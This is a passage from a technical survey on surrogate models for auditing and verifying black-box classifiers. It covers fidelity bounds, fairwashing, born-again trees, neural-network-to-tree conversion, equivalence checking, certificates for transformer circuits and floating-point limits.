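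Safety rules often concern rare inputs. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous combination of signs. A random sample of 15,000 patients, enough for the PAC guarantee above, has a 22 per cent chance of containing no such patient. An overall fidelity figure is little help for such a small group, for the same reason that it only weakly bounds the group's approval rate. The auditor can sample these patients deliberately, but only if they know in advance which combinations are dangerous.

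An attacker searches for useful inputs rather than drawing them at random. Someone who wants a fraudulent loan application approved can keep changing its details until the bank's classifier accepts it. A disagreement between the surrogate and the classifier on one input in a billion has almost no effect on fidelity, but it matters a great deal if the attacker finds that input.

### Surrogates with guaranteed trade-offs

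Some methods for building surrogates come with proofs. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) look for the best compromises between accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy means agreement with the black box on a sample, and simplicity is scored higher for small models that use features the user prefers. A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no other in its class is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

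Their surrogates are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The method encodes the choice of diagram as a weighted logical formula, and a solver finds the values that satisfy the required clauses and maximise the total weight of the optional ones. After each solution, the algorithm searches for more accurate diagrams that are less simple, and for simpler ones that are less accurate. It continues until it has covered every optimal trade-off.

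One of their examples is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. A monitoring module decides when the aircraft can rely on the camera, and the user wants a readable account of that module. The solver found, among others, these three diagrams:

- One asks only about the time of day. It agrees with the module on 61 per cent of the sample and scores 0.95 for simplicity.
- One asks about clouds, time and starting position. It agrees on 94 per cent and scores 0.71.
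- One asks about position and time. It agrees on 90 per cent and scores 0.89.

The last diagram's agreement is 4 points lower, but its rule is much simpler. According to that rule, the aircraft can rely on the camera at any hour if it starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, but only between 8 a.m. and noon if it starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away.

The solver proves that no diagram in the class offers a better trade-off on the sample. Torfah and colleagues use PAC bounds to extend this result beyond the sample. Let M be the number of diagrams in the class, γ the permitted error and ε the probability of failure. The required number of samples is at most log(M/ε)/γ if some diagram in the class matches the black box exactly, and at most 2 log(2M/ε)/γ² otherwise. Their main experiments assume that an exact match exists, although this is usually not known. With γ = ε = 0.05, the assumption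 reduces the number of samples required for the runway module from about 14,000 to 333.

Even the larger sample guarantees only that the chosen diagram is nearly as good as the best one in its class. Torfah and colleagues note that this diagram may still not be close to the black box. A solver could easily prove that the runway diagram never relies on the camera when the aircraft starts more than 2.5 metres from the centreline. But the module disagrees with the diagram on 10 per cent of the sample, and the guarantee does not rule out disagreement when the aircraft starts that far away.

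The method is also slow on larger problems, partly because the formula grows with the sample. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes several of the same researchers, replaces the global guarantee with a local one. Half of the time budget goes to a randomised search that grows many decision trees and keeps the best. A solver then checks whether each of these trees can be improved within a small window of accuracy and simplicity. If so, the better tree replaces it and the check is repeated. On the runway task, all but one of the trees from the search were already globally optimal, and the solver improved the remaining one from 91.6 to 91.8 per cent agreement. On two larger tasks, the 2021 tool produced nothing in 20 minutes, while the new one found at least four trees for each and proved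 two of them locally optimal.

The search is fast, but its statistical guarantee is loose. Joshi and colleagues set the permitted error to 0.25 and the probability of failure to 0.1, so a tree that agrees with the black box on 90 per cent of the sample may have a true fidelity of only 65 per cent. The margin is this wide because the search picks its trees after seeing the sample, so the guarantee has to hold for every tree in the class at once. Testing a single finished tree on a fresh sample of the same size, roughly 430 inputs for the runway task, would narrow the margin to about 6 percentage points.

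### A blinded audit of clinical models

How well surrogates expose faults in practice is an empirical question. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the 2026 study in which a language model audited clinical models through queries, gives a fairly direct answer, because the researchers knew where the faults were. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of the eight clean models they made three flawed copies, with one flaw in each:

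- In one copy, the model underestimated the risk of a subgroup by one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent.
- In another, the effect of an established risk factor ran in the wrong direction.
- In the third, the risk jumped by one unit at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It had to write a surrogate for each model and list any problems. The researchers fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

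The surrogates were very faithful, reproducing on average 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9 per cent for surrogates that an analyst fitted. But they had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's, so they would be hard for a clinician to read. Fidelity was lowest for neural networks, and giving the auditor the weights of two of them barely improved it.

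The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same model, a logistic regression that predicted death. The researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder in this model, the smallest of the planted reversals. Low fidelity probably does not explain the failures, since the surrogates matched the logistic regressions more closely than they matched any other kind of model. Even with a faithful surrogate, an auditor still has to work out which of its many terms is a mistake.

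These results are encouraging for large and common faults. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the success rate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 80 to 99 per cent. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The planted subgroups contained 6 to 13 per cent of patients, and each planted step affected at least a fifth, so the study did not test for flaws that affect one patient in 10,000. A script the researchers wrote to search for these kinds of flaw by querying the models found all 24.

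### Surrogates made to mislead

The auditor in the stroke study was trying to describe the models accurately, but a company facing a lawsuit or an inspection may prefer a flattering surrogate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "fairwashing" for creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and demonstrated it with an algorithm, LaundryML.

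LaundryML produces rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that applies decides the label. It labels people with the black box's decisions and then searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK,

where K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. With β = 0 this is ordinary surrogate fitting, and a higher β puts more weight on looking fair. The algorithm lists many good solutions, from which a dishonest company can pick the most convenient.

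In one test, the black box was a random forest that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. Aïvodji and colleagues considered only rule lists with at most half this gap and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often. It agreed on 90.8 per cent of people, but its gap was only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, they approximated a forest with a gap of 17 points by a rule list with a gap of 8, though the two agreed on only 74.8 per cent of people. They also tested a version of the algorithm for individual complaints. For every woman in the census test who had received an unfavourable prediction, and for whom the forest was noticeably unfair among people similar to her, it found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and had no gap among those people.

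A fidelity of 74.8 per cent might make an auditor suspicious. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports higher figures from a broader study of four datasets and several kinds of black box and surrogate. Logistic regressions with at most half the unfairness of the black box agreed with it on more than 92 per cent of people in the income data, 96 per cent in bank marketing, 81 per cent in reoffending and 90 per cent in credit default. The credit result is less impressive because the black boxes' unfairness gaps were at most 4 points in that dataset, compared with 14 to 31 points in the reoffending data.

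A change in fidelity is a poor warning sign of such a surrogate. In the 2021 experiments, fidelity was about as high for people the surrogate had not been tailored to, and even for other black boxes trained on the same task. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews other detection methods. An auditor can compare fidelity across groups, since a large difference suggests manipulation, but any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. The review concludes that no method eliminates fairwashing in general.

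Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading surrogates deceive people. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. The classifier was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show some students the classifier itself.

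The main study showed each of 41 students either the classifier or one of three surrogates and tested whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
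| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the welcome features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written comments, the students mostly based their answers on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

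A larger test sample would not have exposed the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured fidelity on roughly 8,000 defendants, enough to estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points. The surrogate with only the welcome features agreed with the classifier on nearly all defendants, since other facts about a defendant can serve as proxies for race and gender. A solver would also immediately confirm that the surrogate treats defendants who differ only in race identically, because race does not appear in it, but the classifier has separate rules for African American defendants.

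### Using a surrogate to find faults

A defender of surrogates can reply that their main use is to find faults, and that this does not require equivalence because the auditor can check a suspected fault on the original. For example, the alarm's surrogate stays silent for a patient with a fast pulse and fever but normal oxygen. A nurse who finds this worrying can enter the same signs into the real alarm, and it sounds. That one query shows that the fault is in the surrogate and not the alarm, so the surrogate's inaccuracy did no harm.

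Hong and colleagues build this check into their method. When their algorithm finds a small change that alters the automaton's label, they submit the changed sequence to the network. If the network's label changes too, the sequence is a counterexample to the network's robustness. If not, they use the sequence to improve the automaton.

This reply is correct, and it explains why surrogates remain useful to auditors, but some suspicions, such as a claim about a subgroup's average risk, take many queries to check. Auditors can also have many suspicions to discard. In the stroke study, the auditor reported 1,089 problems that a program could check on the models, and 60 per cent of them failed the check. Most of those described something real but too small to count, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find. Queries also show only what a model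 does, and deciding whether it is a fault may take an expert. Bastani and colleagues used their extracted tree to spot a causal problem in the diabetes model, and asked a physician to validate it.

The check also assumes that the system answering the auditor is the one in use. A company can recognise an audit and give the auditor fairer answers than it gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes a partial defence, in which the auditor compares the answers with its own labelled dataset. This limits how much unfairness the company can hide, if the dataset stays secret.

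Finally, a surrogate can direct attention only to faults that it reflects. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool that could explain the bail classifier in whatever way they chose, including separately by race, and only one trusted the classifier. The students who saw a single surrogate without race had nothing to prompt them to consider it. An automated search of that surrogate would not have helped them either, because it could never return two defendants who differ only in race as a counterexample. To find such a pair, an auditor has to think of race independently and query the classifier itself.

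## Surrogates proved equivalent, and what the proof costs

A proof about the surrogate g holds for the original model f if the two agree on every input in the domain. Developers can guarantee this agreement by deriving g from f's internals with steps that never change a label, or they can fit g by any method and then have a solver check that no input makes the models differ. Unless the domain is small enough to query in full, both methods require f's model file, so an outsider cannot normally use them on a secret classifier.

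### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, turn a tree ensemble into a single tree that gives the same label on every possible input, and look for the smallest such tree. The term "born-again" comes from Breiman and Shang (1996), who trained a single tree on an ensemble's outputs without guaranteeing that the two would agree.

The method starts by collecting the thresholds that the ensemble's trees use for each feature. If the trees compare age with 40, 55 and 70, the age axis falls into four intervals. Doing this for every feature cuts the input space into boxes, called cells. No tree's answer changes inside a cell, so the ensemble gives each cell a single label. With hⱼ thresholds on feature j, there are

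(h₁ + 1) × (h₂ + 1) × … × (hₚ + 1)

cells. The hospital alarm has one threshold per feature and therefore eight cells, which are its eight inputs. Ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion.

The next step is dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing the answers. The smaller problems concern regions, which are boxes made of neighbouring cells. Let Φ(R) be the depth of the shallowest tree that reproduces the ensemble's labels throughout the region R. If all cells in R have the same label, Φ(R) = 0. Otherwise the tree has to split R at some threshold, and

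Φ(R) = min over all splits of [1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part))].

In the alarm example, the region with low oxygen and a fast pulse has Φ = 0, because the alarm sounds with or without fever. With low oxygen and a normal pulse, the label depends on fever, so Φ = 1. The low-oxygen region therefore has Φ = 1 + max(0, 1) = 2. By symmetry, the normal-oxygen region also has Φ = 2, so the full tree has depth 3.

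That tree has six leaves, and no equivalent tree has fewer. If one leaf covered both "low oxygen and fast pulse" and "low oxygen and fever", the path to it could not test pulse or fever, so the leaf would also cover low oxygen alone, for which the alarm does not sound. Each of the three inputs with exactly two signs therefore needs its own leaf, and by the same reasoning, so does each of the three inputs with exactly one sign.

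Larger ensembles have too many regions to examine each one. Ten features with nine thresholds each give about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The algorithm uses two observations to skip most of them. First, a region needs a tree at least as deep as any region inside it does, which gives lower bounds that let the algorithm stop early on searches that cannot succeed. Second, if the left part of a split needs a deeper tree than the right part, the algorithm can ignore all thresholds further right, because they only enlarge the left part.

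Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. A method that was fast for every ensemble would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A list of k clauses can be turned into an ensemble with one small tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise, plus k − 1 trees that always vote 0. By majority vote, this ensemble outputs 1 only when all k clauses hold, so it is equivalent to a single leaf labelled 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the list. Even checking a one-leaf surrogate can thus be hard, and Vidal and colleagues point out that their proof also covers checking a finished tree.

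Many practical cases are still manageable. Vidal and colleagues trained random forests on six datasets, using ten trees per forest and a maximum depth of three. The figures below are averages over ten forests per dataset.

| Task | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an equivalent tree | Seconds to find that tree | Leaves in the shallowest equivalent tree | The shallowest tree after pruning |
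|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 1,381 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 0.1 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 0.2 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsar detection | 43 | 12 | 0.01 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 18 | 460 | 79 |
| Wheat varieties | 56 | 215 | 6 | 451 | 22 |

For credit risk, the equivalent tree has fewer leaves than the forest and takes a fraction of a second to find. For breast cancer, it has 890 leaves although the dataset contains only 683 patients, so more than 200 leaves describe combinations of features that no patient in the data has. Some of these combinations may be impossible, such as a pregnant man in a medical dataset, but the tree has to copy the forest's behaviour on them too.

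Vidal and colleagues therefore tried pruning, which removes any split that has no training sample on one of its sides. The shallowest breast cancer tree shrank from 2,279 leaves to 36, and its accuracy on new patients fell only from 95.3 to 94.6 per cent. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the original model in regions without training data, and some properties have to be checked there. Verifying individual fairness, for example, requires comparing a real applicant with an otherwise identical applicant of another race, who may well fall in such a region. A safer way to shrink the tree is to specify which combinations of feature values are impossible and prove equivalence on all the others.

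The exact algorithm's run time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster variant samples 1,000 cells from a region and chooses the split that best separates their labels. If all the sampled cells have the same label, the algorithm makes a leaf only if a solver proves that the entire region has that label. The resulting tree is still equivalent to the forest, but on average it is 23 per cent deeper than the shallowest tree and has 20 per cent more leaves than the minimum. The variant takes 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds to find the tree with the fewest leaves. It also took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 samples. However, all these forests are small, and developers often use hundreds of deeper trees.

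### Compiling ensembles into decision diagrams

A tree has to repeat a question on every branch where the answer matters. In the alarm's six-leaf tree, the question about fever appears twice, once for patients with low oxygen and a normal pulse and once for those with normal oxygen and a fast pulse. Both groups have one sign so far, so the rest of the decision is the same. The branches of a decision diagram can rejoin, so both groups can share one question about fever, and the diagram needs four questions instead of five.

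*Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) develops ways to convert whole ensembles into equivalent diagrams or trees. The basic method follows each tree in turn and records its vote until the votes determine a label. A naive implementation produces an enormous structure. Murtovi's methods remove paths that no input can follow, such as one that requires a petal to be both shorter than 2 centimetres and longer than 3, and skip the remaining trees once their votes can no longer change the result.

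In one small example, four trees classify irises by petal and sepal measurements. Together they contain 11 tests, with several slightly different thresholds for the same feature. The compiled diagram has only two tests and can be read at a glance. If the petal is shorter than 2.5 centimetres, the flower is *Iris setosa*. Otherwise it is *versicolor* if the petal is narrower than 1.75 centimetres and *virginica* if not.

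A model has to be compiled only once. Murtovi reports that his algorithms compile models more than ten times faster than earlier approaches, and that the compiled models then yield formal explanations several orders of magnitude faster than solver-based methods. An equivalent surrogate is therefore most useful when people have many questions about the same model. Compilation can also show whether two ensembles are equivalent. With yes/no features and a fixed order of questions, every function has exactly one fully simplified diagram, so two models are equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical. The alarm's diagram has four questions and the diagram of its surrogate g = o has one, so the two models are not equivalent.

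### Converting a neural network into a tree

The trees in an ensemble compare single features with thresholds, which divides the input space into a grid of cells. A neural network combines its features in weighted sums, so it has no such grid. But a ReLU unit has only two modes. It passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, each of the network's final scores is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to convert networks into equivalent trees.

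Their algorithm starts with the whole input space and applies three rules to each region:

- If some unit can be in either mode within the region, split the region according to that unit's mode.
- If all modes are settled but two labels can each have the highest score, split the region according to which of the two scores is higher.
- If only one label can have the highest score, make a leaf with that label.

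The algorithm uses a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to check whether each possible part of a split contains any inputs. This keeps it from adding branches that no input can reach.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the rules with a network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and one hidden unit, which outputs max(x₁, 0). The scores for its three labels are 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's output. The algorithm first splits on whether x₁ is positive. If it is not, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the label is 1. If it is, a second split assigns label 1 when x₁ is at most 0.001 and label 3 when it is larger. The resulting three-leaf tree is equivalent to the network but not minimal, because a single split on whether x₁ is greater than 0.001 would give the same labels.

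They call the result a "soft" decision tree because each question passes a weighted sum through a smooth function before comparing it with 0.5. The outcome depends only on whether the sum is positive, so every input still follows exactly one path.

The size of the tree depends strongly on the number of inputs. For a network with n inputs, Chang and colleagues' proof bounds the number of nodes by a product with one factor for each hidden layer. A layer of w units contributes

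C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n),

where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the w units. For a fixed n, this grows only polynomially with w, whereas the worst-case size of earlier exact conversions was exponential in the width of the layers. But for a layer of 32 units, the factor is 529 with two inputs, 41,449 with four and about 4.1 billion with 20.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems. In one, which has two inputs, an underpowered car must reach a hilltop, and the network chooses between accelerating left, accelerating right and idling. In the other, which has four, a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The networks are classifiers of a kind, since they assign each state one of a few actions. Every conversion from network to tree took less than a minute. The researchers then used a solver to check whether the controller achieves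 its goal from every state in a set of starting states. When the reachable states were computed one or two steps at a time, the solver was up to 21 times faster on the car's tree than on its network, and up to twice as fast for the pole.

They propose verifying the tree and continuing to run the network, which is legitimate because the two are equivalent. However, they used their own solver for both models and leave broader comparisons with the best verification tools to later work. The system that the model controls also remains hard to reason about after conversion. When the solver had to treat all time steps at once, it ran for more than 60,000 seconds on a network with a single hidden unit if the car had more than 38 steps to reach the goal. It exceeded the same limit on the equivalent three-leaf tree beyond 64 steps, and on every controller in the pole task beyond ten.

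### Asking a solver for a disagreement

Equivalence by construction restricts the choice of surrogate. A developer who already has a surrogate can instead use a solver to search for an x in the domain with f(x) ≠ g(x). If the solver proves that no such x exists, the models are equivalent.

For the alarm, the solver must find values that make exactly one of "o + p + t ≥ 2" and "o = 1" true. Suppose it tries o = 1. Then g sounds the alarm, so f must not, which requires p = 0 and t = 0. The solver returns this input, in which only oxygen is low.

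The developer can use the counterexample to repair the surrogate and run the solver again. Suppose the new surrogate raises the alarm for low oxygen combined with at least one other sign. It then has four leaves, and the solver returns another counterexample, a patient with a fast pulse and fever but normal oxygen. Once the developer fixes this case too, no disagreement remains and the solver derives a contradiction. The surrogate has grown from two leaves to six, the minimum for any tree equivalent to f.

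### Why the check is as hard as verifying the original

Suppose that the surrogate is a tree with m leaves. The leaf i covers a box Bᵢ and assigns it the label cᵢ. The two models are equivalent exactly when

f(x) = cᵢ for every x in Bᵢ, for each i from 1 to m.

Each of these conditions is a safety rule about f, so checking the 890-leaf breast cancer tree for equivalence means verifying 890 safety rules on the forest.

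For the alarm's two-leaf surrogate, one of these rules is the property the developer wanted to verify, that low oxygen always triggers the alarm. As with agreement on a single region, the extra work is worthwhile only if it makes later questions easier to answer or if people want to read the surrogate.

In the worst case, checking equivalence is at least as hard as checking safety rules, because every safety rule is a claim that f is equivalent to a constant model on some region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same label is coNP-complete. Verifying a single ReLU network was already known to be coNP-complete, so in complexity theory the two tasks count as equally hard. A disagreement between two networks is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that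 none exists.

Worst-case results do not rule out success on particular models. Vidal and Ferry cite studies in which solvers for one broad class of optimisation problems became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards, through better algorithms and hardware. The difficulty can also vary between datasets. Among the six that Vidal and colleagues used, the search for the tree with the fewest leaves took a hundredth of a second for pulsars and 23 minutes for breast cancer.

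An equivalence check can also end without an answer. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) trains small neural circuits to compute relations, such as whether one person is another's sister or whether a path of at most six edges connects two points in a graph. It then derives a logical formula from each circuit by bounding the circuit's output in every possible case. In one circuit, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. These bounds prove that the sign of the output computes "has a father". The last step is to check whether the derived formula is equivalent to the intended one on every family or graph in the domain, however large.

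The proof procedure succeeded for 96 of 140 training runs. The rest either had a counterexample or remained inconclusive. On the sister relation, six of the ten circuits made no errors on the validation and test data, but the procedure proved only one circuit correct. Hara and Watanabe designed the circuits with verification in mind and added a penalty during training to make output signs easier to determine. A developer with an ordinary network and an ordinary surrogate has none of these advantages.

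### Comparing two similar networks

Engineers often compress a neural network before using it, for instance by rounding its weights or by pruning, which deletes connections. They then want to know whether the compressed network still behaves like the original. To check this, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) takes two networks f and f′ with the same layout of layers and units, a box of inputs and a tolerance ε, and tries to prove that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the box. It returns "verified" if it finds a proof and "undetermined" if it runs out of time.

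Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds gives loose bounds on their difference, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. In Paulsen and Wang's analogy, if x lies between −1 and 1, then 3x − x lies between −2 and 2. But bounding 3x and x separately gives −3 to 3 and −1 to 1, and subtracting these ranges gives −4 to 4.

NeuroDiff instead compares each unit with its counterpart in the other network and carries the difference forward layer by layer. In a small example with rounded weights, bounding each network's output separately put the difference between the two outputs between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff, an earlier tool that also works layer by layer, narrowed this to between −3.11 and 2.56. NeuroDiff narrowed it further, to between −1.65 and 1.18, by using tighter approximations of the difference between two ReLU units and by letting some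 errors cancel in later layers. On 49 networks, it was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

A small difference in scores does not guarantee equal labels. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences greatly helped their tool, VeryDiff, prove that scores are close, but slowed it down when proving that labels are equal. Their explanation resembles the margin argument for transferring proofs. If one network's top label may be tied with the runner-up, even a tiny permitted difference in scores allows the other network to choose a different label.

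They therefore propose a weaker guarantee, that the new network gives the same label wherever the original one is confident. Networks commonly convert scores into confidence values that add up to 1. If the winning label's confidence is at least δ, its score leads every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)),

which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99. This lead gives the solver room to absorb the difference between the networks. On a benchmark of pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 such claims, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On claims that both tools proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster.

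The guarantee is useful for transferring safety proofs, but it leaves out uncertain cases, and for a hospital those borderline patients may matter most. Suppose it holds for δ = 0.9 and a solver has shown that the pruned network always sounds the alarm in some region. The original network can then fail to sound it there only when its own confidence is below 90 per cent.

Neither tool helps much with the usual kind of surrogate. NeuroDiff and VeryDiff are effective because each unit in one network has a counterpart with similar weights in the other. A decision tree fitted to a network's labels has no such counterparts, and its output jumps at thresholds where the network's scores change gradually. The two models can be compared only at their final outputs, where no useful information about shared structure remains, so the comparison requires general verification methods, with one safety rule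 for each leaf.

### Certificates for parts of language models

Large language models are far too big for these methods, so some researchers try to certify small parts of them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* studies circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections inside a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that carries out one task, such as deciding whether a piece of text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark.

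When the circuit contains operations that a solver cannot handle, the method uses a surrogate. It fits a small ReLU network to the circuit's outputs and compares this surrogate with a short program that people can read. A claim that the program describes the full model on a domain D rests on three equivalences:

1. The circuit makes the same choice as the full model on every input in D.
2. The surrogate makes the same choice as the circuit on every input in D.
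3. The program makes the same choice as the surrogate on every input in D.

The solver proves the third claim. The second can be checked by trying every input if D is finite and small. If any step is checked only on a sample, the conclusion is only as strong as that sample.

In a bracket-matching task, the solver proved that a short program agrees with the surrogate on the entire domain. In a quotation-mark task, a candidate program agreed with every example in a finite dataset, but the solver found a three-token counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. Given this input, the program output a double closing mark, while both the circuit and the surrogate output a single one. The double mark looks like better punctuation, but the program was meant to describe the circuit, so its output was wrong. No other program in the restricted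 family that the researchers considered was equivalent either.

The successful certificate covers only sequences of limited length, a choice between two tokens and one circuit, not the model's other outputs. It supports conclusions about the full model only if the first equivalence also holds. According to the paper, a circuit chosen because it solves the task well may not behave like the model it comes from. The paper also tests direct verification, without a surrogate, on a purpose-built model with about 8,000 parameters. This worked on two domains of 128 sequences each, where running every input would also have established equivalence. Direct verification remained infeasible for a model the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

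*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses "certificate" for a different kind of evidence. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which transforms the output of the one before. BlockCert builds a replacement for each block, runs both versions on a set of prompts and records how far their outputs differ. The certificate contains these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the test and check that the files are unchanged.

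For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the harder of two test sets contained ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. A block counts as certified if its replacement reproduces the output closely for at least 94 per cent of tokens and a similar condition holds for the model's prediction errors. Andric states that this is evidence about the recorded prompts, not a guarantee for others. The replacements also simplify nothing, because they copy the original weights. They set out each block's computation in a standard form that researchers can inspect and edit, but a person cannot read it as a rule.

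Andric does prove a general theorem, with a proof that the program Lean has checked. Let εᵢ be the largest possible error of block i, and let Lᵢ limit how much the block can magnify a difference in its input. The error of the complete model is then at most

Σᵢ εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

Applying this to every input requires values of εᵢ that hold for every input, and Andric has only measured them on prompts. The values of Lᵢ are also very large, with Andric's estimates for five TinyLlama blocks ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000. According to the formula, an error of 0.002 could grow to about 2 × 10²³ after passing through five blocks with L = 160,000. The largest difference Andric observed in the reassembled model was 2.13.

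### Equivalent trees that nobody can read

Exact surrogates may be no easier to understand than the originals. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) raises this concern about born-again trees, which may grow too large to interpret. In the breast cancer tree with 890 leaves, for example, a person could follow the path for a single patient but could hardly keep the whole rule in mind.

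The objection is even stronger for neural networks. Chang and colleagues' construction shows that ReLU networks that output labels are, in a precise sense, decision trees. But an equivalent tree may need an enormous number of leaves, and its questions are hard to interpret because each one compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero. A nurse can make sense of "Is the blood oxygen below 85 per cent?" but not of a question about 0.31 times oxygen minus 1.7 times pulse plus 18 further terms.

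Sometimes the trouble comes from choosing trees as the surrogate class. A larger version of the hospital alarm might monitor 15 signs and sound when at least eight are present. By the same argument that gave six leaves for three signs, each input with exactly eight signs needs its own leaf, and so does each input with exactly seven. There are 6,435 of each, so the smallest equivalent tree has 12,870 leaves. An equivalent decision diagram needs only 64 questions, because it can merge all patients who have the same number of signs so far. A scoring system can also be exactly equivalent, and its complete rule fits on one line: count the signs and sound the alarm if there are eight or more.

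So a huge equivalent tree does not prove that a classifier is beyond human understanding, but a developer who wants a readable copy has to find a class of models in which a short one exists. For many black boxes there may be no such class. A long equivalent copy can still be useful to a solver, and a proof about it still holds for the original. But it is worth using only if it saves time, as it did in Chang and colleagues' car task, since it cannot serve as an interpretable replacement for the black box.

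### Exact arithmetic and real programs

Many of these proofs treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, but computers usually store them in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. Two mathematically equivalent formulas may therefore give different results on a computer.

Suppose an alarm adds 0.1 for fever, 0.2 for a fast pulse and 0.3 for low oxygen, and sounds when the total exceeds 0.6. In exact arithmetic it never sounds, since the total is at most 0.6. In the standard 64-bit format, a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.3, gets 0.6000000000000001 for a patient with all three signs, so the alarm sounds. If a second program adds 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.1, it gets 0.6 and the alarm stays silent. A solver that uses exact arithmetic would report that the two programs are equivalent.

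*Towards Verifiable Transformers* acknowledges this limit for its proofs, and Hara and Watanabe likewise prove their results for exact real numbers. Their verifier rounds its bounds outwards, so rounding cannot make it accept a false claim about the exact circuit. But this does not show that the circuit gives the same output when an ordinary program runs it.

BlockCert illustrates how large the effect can be in a big network. Its replacement blocks use the same weights as the originals, and Andric attributes all the differences to how the two programs carry out the calculation. In five selected blocks of TinyLlama, the largest error within each block ranged from about 0.002 to 0.04. The errors accumulated to as much as 2.13 in the reassembled model, although the quality of its predictions hardly changed.

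Developers can narrow the gap on a small finite domain by running both programs on every input, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* does for its directly verified circuits. On a larger domain, they can bound the total rounding error and prove that the winning score always leads by more than that bound. For a network with continuous inputs, this fails near the boundary between two labels, because the lead shrinks to zero there. The certificate then has to exclude a thin band of inputs around each boundary, or the solver has to model every rounding step, which makes the problem harder to solve.

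The problem is much smaller for a random forest that counts whole votes. Its trees only compare features with stored thresholds, and a computer can count a thousand votes without rounding. If the born-again tree uses the same stored thresholds and treats ties the same way, the two programs agree exactly, as proved. Boosted ensembles add up fractional scores, so the order of addition can again affect the result.

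## How hard black boxes and interpretable models are to verify

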